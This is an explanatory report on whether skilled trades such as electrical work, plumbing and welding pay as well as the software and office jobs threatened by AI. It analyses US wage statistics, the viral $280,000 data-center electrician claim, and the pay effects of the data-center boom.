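# Pay in the Skilled Trades and in Software and Information Work, and What It Implies for White-Collar Automation

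## The claim that skilled trades are a refuge from AI, and the terms needed to test it

Skilled trades are manual occupations that people learn largely on the job or through an apprenticeship: electrical work, plumbing, welding and the other construction trades. In the 1970s and 1980s, American school districts began dropping the workshop classes that introduced students to these trades, and by the 2010s the standard advice to anyone worried about finding work was to learn to code. Now that AI systems write code, many employers, investors and public figures in the United States instead present the trades as a refuge from AI, both for young people choosing a career and for office workers who lose their jobs.

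The best-known advocate is Mike Rowe, who hosted the television series *Dirty Jobs* and runs the mikeroweWORKS Foundation, which pays for trade training. "AI is coming for the coders. It's not yet coming for the welders," he said in an interview covered by Fox Business' *Mike Rowe warns AI will hit white-collar workers hardest*. *TV host Mike Rowe slams schools* (Fore, 2026) reports that at a data center in Plano, Texas, he met three electricians under 30 who had no college debt and earned between $240,000 and $280,000 a year. Rival employers had poached all three of them three times in 18 months. Moneywise's *'Existential-alarm bell bad'* quotes him as saying that a couple of million "AI-proof six-figure jobs" are open. *Mike Rowe reveals which trade he'd learn amid skilled labor shortage* (Hays, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he named welding as the trade he would learn if he were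 18 again.

Chris Power, chief executive of Hadrian, a company that automates factories and works for the defense sector, goes further. In March 2026 he predicted that automation would take all white-collar jobs and that "massive hyperinflation in blue-collar salaries" would follow (Angelo 2026, *A CEO trying to reindustrialize America*). He urged parents to tell their children to quit college and get a welding certificate.

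The case for the trades is stronger when it rests on labor shortages and paid training rather than on the $280,000 electricians. Five tradespeople retire for every two who enter, by the count Rowe gives in Lichtenberg (2026), *Mike Rowe on America's great tradesperson shortage*. The AI boom adds to demand because data centers need wiring and plumbing. Ford's *Alliance for America's Skilled Trades Expands with New Companies* (2026) puts openings at 1.7 million a year through 2035, with training programs producing 55 workers for every 100 needed. Apprentices also earn a wage while they learn, whereas students often borrow. So entering a trade now would be a good choice even if nobody in it ever earned six figures, because a person could expect steady work at decent pay, without student debt, in a job that AI cannot yet do.

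Many of the people who make this case also hire tradespeople. Ford, the workwear maker Carhartt, the investment firm BlackRock and Google founded the alliance that produced the 1.7 million figure, and Power says he cannot find enough welders for his own factories. More applicants would help these companies fill jobs and hold down wages. Their pay claims are therefore worth checking against independent data, though this interest does not discredit their forecasts.

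Most of the advice is also aimed at teenagers. Asked where the missing workers would come from, Rowe said they were in the eighth grade. A laid-off office worker in middle age is in a different position. Quartz's *AI can write code, but it can't fix an air conditioner* follows one of them, Jonathan Sterling, a 46-year-old former real-estate executive who took an eight-week, $2,700 course in heating and air-conditioning work after his employer cut jobs. He expected technicians to start at about $25 an hour and planned to move into management once he had some standing in the industry. Lisa Countryman-Quiroz, who runs a California organization that trains people for the trades, told Quartz that cases like his do not amount to an exodus, and that her own trainees are mostly people on low incomes, not former marketing managers. Wangers (2026), in *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of This*, objects that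 "learn a trade" does not address the financial cost and emotional strain of such a switch.

### Five premises

For the trades to be a refuge for displaced office workers, and not just a sound choice for some 18-year-olds, five things have to be true:

1. The trades pay about as well as the office work that AI threatens.
2. The people whom AI displaces are people who would gain from moving.
3. Those people can get into the trades, at their age and with training they can afford.
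4. The trades can absorb them without pay falling.
5. Demand for tradespeople holds up after the office salaries have gone.

Advocates mostly cite pay and shortages, and their pay evidence often compares the trades with something other than white-collar work. A widely repeated figure is that skilled trades pay 32 percent more, but *Carhartt CEO warns schools are steering Gen Z students away* (Fore, 2026) makes clear that the comparison is with other jobs that require no college degree. The figure is useful to a school-leaver who has ruled out college, but an accountant can't use it to judge whether plumbing would match her salary.

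White-collar workers' pay varies too widely to say whether they would gain as a group by moving into the trades. If AI displaced a call-center agent and a senior software developer, an electrician's wage could be a raise for the agent and a steep cut for the developer. Even the developer might gain in a limited sense, if every other job open to him paid less than the trade.

Entering a trade is harder than the shortage figures suggest. Fore reports in the Carhartt article that fewer than half of the people who start a trades apprenticeship finish it, and that only 29 percent of starters are working in a trade within five years of leaving the apprenticeship. These figures describe people who chose a trade rather than people pushed toward one by a layoff.

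Power expects trade pay to soar because tradespeople are scarce, but if office workers entered the trades in large numbers, they would ease that scarcity and put downward pressure on pay. Demand for trade work could also fall if office workers lost income, because households pay for rewiring and new bathrooms largely out of earnings, and many of those earnings come from office jobs.

All five premises assume that machines will not take over the manual work too, which pay data cannot test. Rowe's own wording was "not yet." Power said that Hadrian had begun to automate some of its welding for the US Navy, although he still wants more welders than he can find. Trade advocates concede that "nothing is future-proof" (Fore, 2026, *Skilled trades leaders admit 'nothing is future-proof'*), but they expect AI to assist manual workers rather than replace them.

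### Which workers the words cover

People use "skilled trades" for groups of very different sizes. *Defining the Skilled Trades*, by the labor-market data firm Lightcast, acknowledges that the category has always been loose and defines it as 135 hands-on occupations that require training but no four-year degree. They cover about 20 million US jobs. The employers' alliance counts 124 occupations in *America's Skilled Trades Dashboard*, including locomotive engineers, tire builders, jewelers and ship captains. The 1.7 million yearly openings are therefore spread across all 124 occupations, not just electricians and plumbers. The trade publication Facilities Dive reports 2.1 million yearly openings for Lightcast's list.

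Rowe and Power mean a much smaller group, mainly electricians, welders, plumbers and other construction workers. Official statistics split even this group across categories, so a pay figure for "construction" leaves out welders. Electricians and plumbers fall under construction and extraction, which has 6.4 million jobs in total. Welders fall under production, along with machinists, and air-conditioning mechanics fall under installation and repair.

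On the office side, three terms overlap. The information sector is an official industry group that includes software publishing, telecoms, broadcasting and data processing. Information work is work done mainly by handling information on a computer, in any industry, from software development to customer support. White-collar work is the everyday term for professional, managerial, clerical and sales jobs. Most of these jobs are information work, but some, such as school principal and store manager, involve spending much of the day dealing with people in person.

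The information sector is an industry, whereas information work is defined by occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* explains that statisticians sort workplaces into industries by what the workplace produces, and workers into occupations by what each person does. Average pay in the information sector therefore includes a receptionist at a software publisher and an electrician on a broadcaster's payroll, but not a software developer at a bank, because the bank belongs to finance and insurance. Anyone who wants to know what software developers earn needs figures by occupation.

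### Median, mean and percentile

Suppose five people in an occupation earn $40,000, $50,000, $55,000, $65,000 and $240,000. The median wage is $55,000, because two people earn less and two earn more. The mean is the total divided by the number of people, $450,000 over five, or $90,000. Four of the five earn less than the mean. If the best-paid person gets a raise to $340,000, the mean rises to $110,000 and the median stays the same.

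A percentile is the wage below which a given percentage of workers fall. Four of these five people, or 80 percent, earn less than the top earner, so her $240,000 is the 80th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile. For high earners in a large occupation, people usually cite the 90th percentile, which CareerOneStop's *Wages Help* defines as the wage that 90 percent of workers earn less than and 10 percent earn more than.

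The median is the figure to use for a typical person's prospects, but it covers everyone from first-year apprentices to veterans, so a beginner will usually start below it. The mean is the right figure for total income, because multiplying it by the number of workers gives the whole payroll. If all five jobs disappeared, the economy would lose $450,000 a year in wages, but multiplying the median by five would put the loss at only $275,000. A high percentile gives an idea of what the most successful workers can earn.

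One in ten current electricians earns more than the electricians' 90th percentile, but the share of all beginners who get that far is probably smaller, because the count leaves out people who dropped out of their apprenticeships. Georgetown CEW's *Where Does Economic Opportunity Lie for Blue-Collar Workers?* similarly criticizes headlines about six-figure pay, since only the best-paid electricians, plumbers and air-conditioning mechanics earn that much. It argues that people starting out would do better to ask what they can reasonably expect to earn.

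The mean US wage is well above the median. Across all occupations in May 2025, the mean was $33.54 an hour and the median was $24.51, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Comparing one group's mean with another's median can therefore reverse the result. Construction and extraction workers had a mean wage of $65,360 a year, which is below the mean for all workers ($69,770) but far above the median for all workers (about $51,000 for a full-time year).

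### What the main pay survey measures

Most published figures for median pay in US occupations come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) program. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states run the program, surveying employers at a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces and publishing estimates for about 830 occupations. No other regular source covers occupational pay across the whole US economy in such detail, but the OEWS definition of wages leaves out part of what many people earn.

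OEWS wages are straight-time gross pay, or pay at the ordinary rate before tax. They include commissions, tips, hazard pay and production bonuses, but exclude overtime, extra pay for night shifts, severance pay, benefits and bonuses that don't depend on production. The exclusions affect both groups, since electricians may work long overtime and software developers may get large year-end bonuses. For most occupations, the annual figure is the hourly wage times 2,080 hours (40 hours a week for 52 weeks). It therefore understates the earnings of a tradesperson who works 60-hour weeks and overstates those of one who has no work for two months between projects.

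The survey covers only employees, so it excludes self-employed plumbers who haven't incorporated and partners in unincorporated firms. If a plumber incorporates and draws a salary, the survey counts the salary but not any profit he takes in addition. This gap matters because the prospect of owning a business is a large part of the trades' appeal.

The rules for sorting workers into occupations also affect the pay figures. Apprentices count in the trade they are learning, which lowers that trade's median. Helpers have separate occupations. Supervisors count with the workers they oversee if they spend at least a fifth of their time on the same tasks; otherwise they count in a separate, better-paid category. An electrician promoted to run several crews may therefore drop out of the electricians' figures when her pay rises, and the same happens to a developer who becomes a full-time manager.

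Medians from other surveys may not be comparable with those from OEWS. In the article on Power, Angelo compared welders' median pay of $51,000 in 2024 with roughly $60,000 for all workers, which puts welders well below the typical worker. In OEWS, the median for all workers was only about $51,000 a year later, so the typical welder earned close to what the typical worker did. The $60,000 figure probably covers only full-time workers, whereas OEWS also includes part-time jobs, many of which pay little.

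OEWS is also slow to show changes in pay. Its May 2025 estimates pool six rounds of data going back to November 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts the older wages to the present but warns that sudden changes in pay appear only gradually. If data center construction pushed electricians' pay up sharply in 2026, the May 2025 figures include none of that increase.

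## What the typical worker earns in each kind of job

The median software developer in the United States earns more than twice as much as the median electrician and about two and a half times as much as the median welder. The median customer service representative earns less than either the electrician or the welder. So whether the trades pay about as well as office work depends mainly on which office job a person is leaving.

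In May 2025, annual pay in eight occupations was as follows, with medians only for programmers and user support specialists:

| Occupation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $42,640 | $63,190 | $108,510 |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | $44,150 | $63,800 | $108,420 |
| Carpenters | $40,410 | $60,580 | $99,910 |
| Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers | $39,240 | $53,750 | $77,530 |
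| Software developers | $82,460 | $135,980 | $214,670 |
| Computer programmers | – | $100,390 | – |
| Computer user support specialists | – | $61,860 | – |
| Customer service representatives | $31,750 | $44,770 | $63,590 |

All of these numbers come from the OEWS survey. Three rows come directly from Bureau of Labor Statistics occupational profiles: *Electricians*, *Carpenters*, and *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The last also lists the programmers' median. The user support figure is the Bureau's hourly median of $29.74 multiplied by 2,080 hours. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-4051.00*, part of a Labor Department database of occupations, has the annual figures for customer service.

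The 10th and 90th percentiles for welders come from WageDex, a website that republishes the survey. Orbyt Jobs' *Welder Salary* gives the same numbers, and O*NET OnLine's *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers* confirms the median. The plumbers' row comes from WageDex's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters Salary*, and the recruiting site Hyring lists the same figures.

All four trades pay more than the median of $50,980 for all US workers. Plumbers and electricians earn about 25 percent more than that, carpenters 19 percent more and welders 5 percent more. Welding, which Rowe and Power both recommend, is the lowest paid of the four. The cutoff for the top tenth of earners is also about $31,000 lower for welders than for electricians.

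Part of the reason is where welders work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers* puts 61 percent of them in manufacturing, where the median was $49,740 in May 2024, against $57,310 at specialty trade contractors. The official category also mixes skilled structural welders with people who solder small parts on an assembly line. O*NET OnLine classifies welding as usually taking at most a year of on-the-job training, whereas most electricians serve a four- or five-year apprenticeship. Someone who gets a hard certification and works on construction sites can probably expect more than $53,750, but following the advice by taking an eight-week course leads to an ordinary welding job.

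### How far the pay distributions overlap

Welders and developers have different median pay, and few people in the two occupations earn similar amounts. Nine in ten welders earn less than $77,530, while nine in ten developers earn more than $82,460.

At least 90 percent of welders earn less than $80,000, and at least 90 percent of developers earn more than that. For one welder and one developer picked at random, the chance that the welder earns less than $80,000 and the developer earns more is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The welder can be the better paid in at most 19 percent of such pairs.

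The real share is much lower, because the developer also earns more in most of the remaining pairs. Economists often approximate wages with a lognormal curve, a bell curve in percentage differences instead of dollars. If pay in both jobs roughly follows this kind of curve, the published percentiles imply that the welder earns more in only 2 or 3 percent of pairs.

For a developer considering welding, this means that a pay cut is close to certain, even for someone who was badly paid as a developer and turns out to be an excellent welder. A developer at the 10th percentile who became a median welder would lose 35 percent of her pay. If she reached the welders' 90th percentile, she would still be about $5,000 short of where she started. (The comparison assumes that she could have kept the developer job.)

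Electricians' pay overlaps more with developers' pay. Their median of $63,190 is also below the developers' 10th percentile, so more than half of electricians earn less than nine in ten developers. But pay in the upper half of the trade is more spread out. An electrician at the 90th percentile makes $108,510, which is $27,470 less than the median developer makes but probably more than the lowest-paid quarter of developers make. By the same lognormal approximation, a randomly chosen electrician has a 7 to 9 percent chance of earning more than a randomly chosen developer.

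Plumbers' pay looks almost the same as electricians'. According to Hyring, a quarter of plumbers earn more than $85,110, so slightly over a quarter earn more than the worst-paid tenth of developers. Fewer than a quarter of carpenters do, since their 75th percentile wage is $76,830, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 47-2031.00*.

Changing employers wouldn't raise a typical electrician's pay to that of a typical software developer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, electricians' median pay is $61,570 at electrical contractors (which employ two-thirds of electricians), $74,550 in manufacturing, and $79,820 in government. Even the government median is below the 10th percentile for software developers.

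Location can make a bigger difference. The median plumber in the District of Columbia earned $101,020, according to WageDex, slightly more than the median programmer earned nationally. Programmers in Washington presumably also earn more than the national median, so a fair comparison would use local figures for both jobs.

These wages leave out overtime, business profits and stock pay. They also leave out self-employed people, who make up a quarter of carpenters but 7 percent of electricians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The electricians' row therefore represents its whole trade better than the carpenters' row does.

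### Office work that pays no more than the trades

The pay gap shrinks quickly below the level of software developers. Computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, earn a median of $100,390, 59 percent more than electricians. Only about 92,000 programmers are left, compared with 1.7 million developers. Software testers earn a median of $104,300, but the lowest-paid tenth make less than $61,440, which is below the median for electricians.

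The median pay of computer user support specialists, who help people with their computers and passwords, is about $1,300 (2 percent) lower than that of electricians. It is slightly higher than that of carpenters and about $8,000 higher than that of welders.

Customer service representatives, by contrast, earn less than electricians and welders. The median electrician earns 41 percent more than the median representative, and the median welder earns 20 percent more. A representative has to reach the 90th percentile of the occupation to earn as much as the median electrician. Neither representatives nor electricians normally need a degree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* lists a high school diploma and two to four weeks of training. Other clerical jobs pay about the same or less, with medians of $45,010 for general office clerks, $43,030 for bank tellers and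 $38,010 for receptionists.

Customer service and user support together employ about 3.4 million people, compared with about 2 million developers, programmers and testers. The trades pay as well as the larger group, but not as well as coding and the other jobs people usually have in mind when they talk about information work.

Even for that larger group, the raise would not come immediately. Apprentices earn less than qualified electricians, and a tenth of all electricians earn less than $42,640, which is below the median pay for customer service representatives. A typical representative who started an apprenticeship might therefore take a small pay cut at first and earn more only some years later.

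Professional office jobs fall between these extremes. Based on hourly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median human resources specialist earns $36.51 an hour, or about $75,900 a year, and the median accountant or auditor earns about $83,700. An accountant at the median who became a plumber at the median would take a 24 percent pay cut. A move into the main trades therefore stops being a raise at a salary of around $60,000, well below what most jobs that require a degree in business or computing pay.

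Some less common manual jobs pay more than the typical accountant earns. Median pay is $109,910 for elevator installers and $95,320 for power-line installers. It is lower for roofers, at $55,440, and for construction laborers and helpers, at $46,680.

### Rubio's welders and philosophers

In a Republican presidential debate in November 2015, Senator Marco Rubio of Florida argued for more vocational training, saying, "Welders make more money than philosophers. We need more welders and less philosophers."

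The first sentence was wrong about medians. The official statistics have no category for philosophers, but the closest one, college teachers of philosophy and religion, had a median of about $64,000 in the data available at the time, compared with about $37,000 for welders. The median for college teachers of all subjects was $85,330 in May 2025, still far above that for welders.

These medians show only what typical philosophy professors and welders earn. Few people who study philosophy get a job teaching it, so a student choosing between a philosophy degree and a welding course would need to know what people who start a philosophy degree go on to earn in all jobs, including those who don't finish. People who become professors may also differ from people who become welders in ways that would affect their pay in any job, and the medians can't separate that effect from the effect of the occupation.

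Rubio's second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The country could need more welders even though they earn less than professors, for example if employers had many unfilled welding jobs and universities had hundreds of applicants for each post. Whether there is a shortage depends on vacancies and on how pay is changing, and comparing pay levels reveals little about either.

The same limits apply to the comparison of developers with electricians. The medians are enough to reject the claim that the two jobs pay about the same, but a particular 18-year-old or laid-off developer would need more information to choose between them.

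### Why industry medians give a different picture

Some reports compare industries instead of occupations, which makes the trades look better paid. *Construction Workers Earning Well Above the National Median, Home Builders Association Says* (Simonson, 2026) reports that payroll workers in construction had a median wage of $61,370 in 2025, 20 percent above the national median.

The industry figure is accurate, but it covers everyone on a construction company's payroll, including engineering managers, estimators and accountants. The median for construction trades workers alone was $58,150. The industry figure also leaves out most welders, because they work in factories.

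Construction's lead is smaller among better-paid workers. The top quarter of construction employees earned at least $83,480, less than 4 percent more than the $80,520 threshold for the top quarter of all US employees. Construction has relatively few very low-paid jobs, whereas the national figures include millions of fast food and retail workers, many of them part-time. These workers pull down the national median but have much less effect on the 75th percentile. Construction is thus a good industry for avoiding low pay, but not necessarily for replacing a high salary.

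The information sector's median pay is a poor guide to software pay because the sector also employs telecom installers, call-center staff, camera operators and salespeople, whose pay lowers the median. That median is higher than construction's, but the gap is far smaller than the one between developers and electricians. To match that gap, the information sector's median would have to be above $130,000, and it is well below that.

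Only 10 percent of developers work for software publishers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At least 54 percent work outside the information sector: 29 percent in computer systems design, which official statistics class as a professional service, 11 percent in finance and insurance, 8 percent in manufacturing and 6 percent in company head offices. Software publishers also pay developers unusually well, with a median of $164,550, compared with $132,050 in computer systems design.

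Industry medians are useful for questions about industries, such as how much payroll a region would gain from a construction boom. The occupational figures are more useful to someone deciding whether to change occupations.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Up to May 2025, the survey shows little sign that the pay gap between electricians and developers is closing. It should be closing if tradespeople are getting scarcer and AI is already reducing the demand for developers. The last column below adjusts for consumer prices, which rose 2.4 percent over the year.

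| Occupation | Median, May 2024 | Median, May 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $62,350 | $63,190 | +1.3% | −1.0% |
| Plumbers | $62,970 | $63,800 | +1.3% | −1.1% |
| Welders | $51,000 | $53,750 | +5.4% | +2.9% |
| All construction trades | $56,490 | $58,150 | +2.9% | +0.5% |
| Software developers | $133,080 | $135,980 | +2.2% | −0.2% |
| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% | +0.6% |

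Electricians and plumbers, the two trades that data center construction should help most, got smaller raises than developers, and their pay rose less than prices. The pay gap between the median developer and the median electrician grew from $70,730 to $72,790.

Welders' pay rose 5.4 percent, more than twice the developers' rate. In dollars, the raises were nearly equal ($2,750 for welders and $2,900 for developers), so the pay gap hardly changed. If pay in both occupations kept growing at these rates, welders would catch up with developers in about 30 years.

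Welders' median pay rose 26.5 percent between May 2019 and May 2025, according to WageDex, only slightly more than consumer prices (about 25 percent) and pay in the median occupation (24.5 percent). Welders' pay growth does seem to have picked up lately, though it may not last. Their median pay rose about 2 percent a year between May 2021 and May 2023, from $47,010 to $48,940, and then 4.2 percent in the year to May 2024.

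All of these changes call for some caution because, as Orbyt Jobs notes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not encourage using the survey for comparisons over time. In WageDex's comparison of the 2024 and 2025 releases, median pay for theatrical make-up artists, a small occupation, rose 93 percent, from $50,280 to $97,150, almost certainly because the sample changed. Estimates for large occupations are much less noisy. For welders in May 2021, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the standard error of the mean wage at 0.2 percent.

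The bigger problem for electricians and developers is the delay from pooling three years of data. Four of the six rounds behind the May 2025 estimates were already in the May 2024 estimates, so only about a third of the sample was new. Suppose electricians' pay had jumped 12 percent in early 2025. Only the May 2025 round, about a sixth of the sample, would have recorded the jump directly. If the other five rounds were left unadjusted, the published figure would rise by only about 2 percent. The bureau's adjustment of older wages would capture some of the rest, but probably not all.

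A sudden fall in what employers offer developers would also take up to three years to show up fully in the survey. The survey is therefore good evidence that the gap did not close before 2025, but weak evidence about what has happened since.

### The gap in other countries

The pay gap between software developers and electricians is unusually wide in the United States, at 2.15 to 1. In the United Kingdom it is roughly 1.4 to 1. In the official 2024 earnings survey there, median pay was somewhat below £40,000 a year for full-time electricians and somewhat above £50,000 for programmers and software developers. The ratio is similar in Canada, where the government's job site lists median hourly pay in the mid-30s of Canadian dollars for electricians and in the high 40s for software developers.

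The surveys use different definitions, so small differences between countries mean little. The British figures, for instance, cover full-time employees and include overtime and bonuses, which the American survey mostly excludes. But adjusting for overtime could not plausibly raise a ratio of 1.4 to 2.15.

Most of the difference comes from software pay. At 2024 exchange rates, a British electrician earned roughly four-fifths as much as an American one, and a British developer only about half as much. A developer who moved to an electrician's median wage would take a pay cut of about a quarter in Britain and 54 percent in the United States.

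## Six-figure electricians and the top of each pay distribution

On July 17, 2026, the prediction market Polymarket posted on X, without naming a source, that Gen Z electricians on AI data centers were "reportedly earning up to $280,000 a year." Two days later, the technology site Wccftech dropped the "up to" in its headline, *Data Center Electricians Are Now Earning $280,000 Per Year* (Saleem, 2026). The article compared the figure with a 7.8 percent unemployment rate among computer engineering graduates and embedded the post as evidence.

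The $280,000 figure almost certainly comes from Mike Rowe, because it matches the top of the pay range he gave for the three young electricians in Plano, Texas, at a BlackRock summit in March. A subheading in Fore's article about the summit used the words "upwards of $280,000 a year," which presented Rowe's maximum as a minimum. On Fox Business, Rowe put the pay at around $260,000, according to Moneywise's *Mike Rowe says data center electricians earning $260K are getting ‘poached’*.

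Five months before the summit, Rowe (2025) reported a lower number in *The mikeroweWORKS campaign here in North Texas is working*. A guide on his tour of a data center in Plano had told him that Texas electricians were making $200,000 a year and more. He didn't mention the three electricians in that post, so he may have met them on another visit.

The evidence for the $280,000 figure is therefore Rowe's account of what three people earned. In an interview in the Charles Koch Foundation's *Mike Rowe* (2026), he explains that his foundation was running a campaign to recruit North Texans for data center jobs. That gave him a reason to pick striking examples, but an electrician can earn that much.

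### What it takes to earn $280,000

*Data Center Electrician Pay in 2026* (Jones, 2026) splits the sum into an hourly rate, overtime and a daily travel allowance. Jones works for Classet, which sells hiring software to contractors. He starts from $59.50 an hour, the union rate for qualified electricians in Northern Virginia. But Rowe's electricians were in Texas, where Jones cites newspaper reports of about $35 an hour on data center projects. The table applies both rates to a 50-week year, with time-and-a-half after 40 hours a week.

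| Weekly schedule | At $35 an hour | At $59.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $70,000 | $119,000 |
| 50 hours | $96,250 | $163,625 |
| 60 hours | $122,500 | $208,250 |
| 84 hours, double time on the seventh day | $196,000 | $333,200 |
| 84 hours, plus $130 a day for travel | $241,500 | $378,700 |

An electrician paid the Texas rate reaches the bottom of Rowe's range only if he works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for 50 weeks and also collects a travel allowance. To reach $280,000 on that schedule, he would need about $42 an hour. On 60-hour weeks with the same allowance, he would need $67 an hour, which is more than the Virginia union rate.

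Fifty 84-hour weeks come to 4,200 hours, twice a normal working year. An electrician who makes $280,000 this way earns about $67 an hour, including the allowance. The median software developer's salary works out to $65 an hour for a 40-hour week, though many developers work longer without extra pay, so their actual hourly pay is somewhat lower. The electrician's high total therefore comes mostly from working twice the usual hours.

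The travel allowance is also only partly income. Employers pay it, usually tax-free, to cover lodging and meals for workers away from home. An electrician who spends $90 of the $130 daily allowance on a motel and food keeps $40, and one who lives nearby doesn't receive the allowance.

Few electricians could keep up this schedule for a whole year even if they wanted to. Jones explains that crews work six or seven long days a week at the peak of a project, then drop to five ten-hour days, and that the allowance ends with the phase. Suppose an electrician on the Texas rate works 25 weeks at the peak with the allowance, then 15 weeks of 50 hours close to home, and has no work for the remaining ten weeks of a 50-week year. He would make about $150,000. Jones cites a recruiting firm that gives the same figure for the typical data center electrician's total income.

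Two union managers in Wyoming who place electricians on such projects doubted the higher figures when Jean (2026) interviewed them for *Data Centers Behind Huge Pay For Electricians, As High As $260,000*. Fred Morrow said he would be "a hero" if he could get his members $260,000, and that most people don't want to follow premium jobs from state to state and live in a trailer. The best-paid crew he knew of made $190,000, including benefits and allowances. Jerry Payne, the other manager, put the average for qualified electricians around Casper at $120,000 with benefits.

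Nobody has published a count of electricians who make $280,000. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. If 100,000 of them work on data centers, and one in ten of those travels and works seven-day weeks all year, that is 10,000 people, or slightly more than 1 percent of the trade. Both assumptions are probably generous.

### What the official wage leaves out

The OEWS survey would show lower pay for the electricians in the headline because it excludes overtime, shift premiums, and payments for lodging and meals. At $35 an hour, each would be recorded as earning $72,800 a year, about 15 percent more than the median electrician.

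The omission is smaller for an ordinary electrician but still matters. The median wage is about $30 an hour. Ten hours of overtime a week all year would add nearly $24,000 and bring the total to about $87,000, slightly above the survey's 10th percentile for developers. Night shifts add a few dollars an hour on some sites. Developers rarely get overtime, so the omission means the survey understates pay in the trades but not in software.

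People often quote union pay as a package that combines wages with the employer's payments for health insurance and pensions. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data on employers' costs, benefits make up roughly 40 percent of compensation for union workers in private industry and slightly under 30 percent for nonunion workers. At those shares, the wage in Casper's $120,000 package would be about $72,000 to $84,000. Comparing the whole package with an office worker's salary overstates the electrician's advantage, because the office worker usually has benefits too.

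Including benefits narrows the gap somewhat. An electrician with the median wage and union-level benefits would cost an employer about $105,000 a year, and a median developer with benefits at 30 percent of total compensation would cost about $194,000. The ratio of developer to electrician pay falls from 2.15 to about 1.8. But only about three in ten electricians belong to a union, and for the rest the ratio hardly changes.

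For software developers, the survey leaves out year-end bonuses and stock. Most developers get little or no stock, but at the largest technology companies it can make up a third or more of a senior engineer's pay. An engineer with a $215,000 salary and $120,000 a year in stock would appear in the survey at $215,000, around the developers' 90th percentile.

Stock grants have also been worth far more than employers planned. Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that the value of seven companies at the center of the AI buildout more than tripled after ChatGPT's launch. Companies usually grant a fixed number of shares, which the employee receives over several years, so an engineer hired at one of these companies before the boom could have received two or three times the value in the offer letter. The same engineer would lose a lot if the share price fell.

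Overtime is common among rank-and-file electricians, while large stock grants go mainly to a well-paid minority of developers. Counting all pay, including overtime and stock, would probably narrow the percentage gap between the two medians and put the best-paid developers further ahead of the best-paid electricians who work for a wage.

### Owning a contracting firm

The richest people in the trades mostly own businesses, and the survey leaves out their profits. The best evidence on these owners comes from tax records. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick, 2019) linked 11 million US firms to their owners. It covers firms whose owners report the profits on their personal tax returns, as the owners of most small and medium-sized contractors do.

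They found that 69 percent of people in the top 1 percent of incomes received income from such firms in 2014. Typical owners were doctors, lawyers, consultants, car dealers and beverage distributors, often with a single regional business and a few dozen employees. An electrical or plumbing contractor with 50 workers fits this description, so advocates are right that a tradesperson can become rich without a degree.

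Smith and colleagues also found that a firm's profits fell by about three-quarters after its owner retired or died early. Most of the income was therefore a return to the owner's skills and contacts rather than to money invested in the firm.

For a contractor, though, the relevant skills are mainly winning contracts, pricing jobs and keeping good crews. Take a plumber whose firm makes $300,000 a year before she pays herself. If she could hire another plumber for $65,000 to do her site work and a manager for $110,000 to run the office, the remaining $125,000 would be her return for owning the firm, including the risk that it fails. Only the $65,000 is a wage for plumbing, and someone deciding whether to learn the trade can count on earning something like that. The other $235,000 depends on being good at business.

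Ownership is also open to only a minority of electricians at any one time. The United States has roughly 70,000 electrical contracting firms with employees, or about one for every eleven electricians, and many of them are small. About half of new American businesses close within five years. The tax study covered owners who had already reached high incomes, so it doesn't show how likely an apprentice is to become one of them.

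Starting a firm is probably easier in the trades than in most office occupations, since a licensed electrician can begin with a van, tools and insurance. But developers also start companies and work as independent consultants. A fair comparison would match owners of contracting firms with owners of software firms, and employed electricians with employed developers.

### What data centers have done to pay and jobs

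Data center construction has raised pay in the trades faster than pay has risen elsewhere, but by far less than the amounts in headlines. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG of the 12 states with the most data center construction. Between early 2024 and early 2026, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists in those states rose nearly 7 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent across all industries nationwide. After two years, these tradespeople earned about 6 percent more than they would have if their pay had grown at the national average rate.

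The boom has also raised pay unevenly within the trade. In the first quarter of 2026, pay was up 6.7 percent from a year earlier at electrical contractors that work on nonresidential buildings, but only 2.6 percent at residential contractors. KPMG found no wider gap in data going back to 2000.

These figures help explain why OEWS showed electricians' median pay growing only 1.3 percent in the year to May 2025. KPMG's data extend almost a year later, and the 7 percent covers only the busiest states. Weekly pay also rises with longer hours, so some of the 7 percent may come from overtime rather than higher pay for the same hours.

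Job advertisements suggest a larger premium. Jones cites an analysis by the job site Indeed in which data center installation jobs paid 42 percent more than other installation and maintenance jobs. The $35 rate on Texas data centers is 75 percent more than the $20 or so that small homebuilders there pay. But data center employers may want more experienced people, so an electrician who moved from houses to data centers would not necessarily get a raise that large.

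Data center builders can afford to pay more because labor is a small part of their costs and delay is expensive. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, told Osmonbekov that these builders also pay for overtime, travel, meals and housing to bring in workers from elsewhere. Clients on ordinary projects watch costs closely. Fortune (2025) reports that the hiring platform Skillit puts average pay for construction workers in 40 trades at $62,000 on projects other than data centers.

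The effect on jobs is easier to see. Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centers had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction employment (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Their June estimate was 212,000. They also counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies had attributed to AI.

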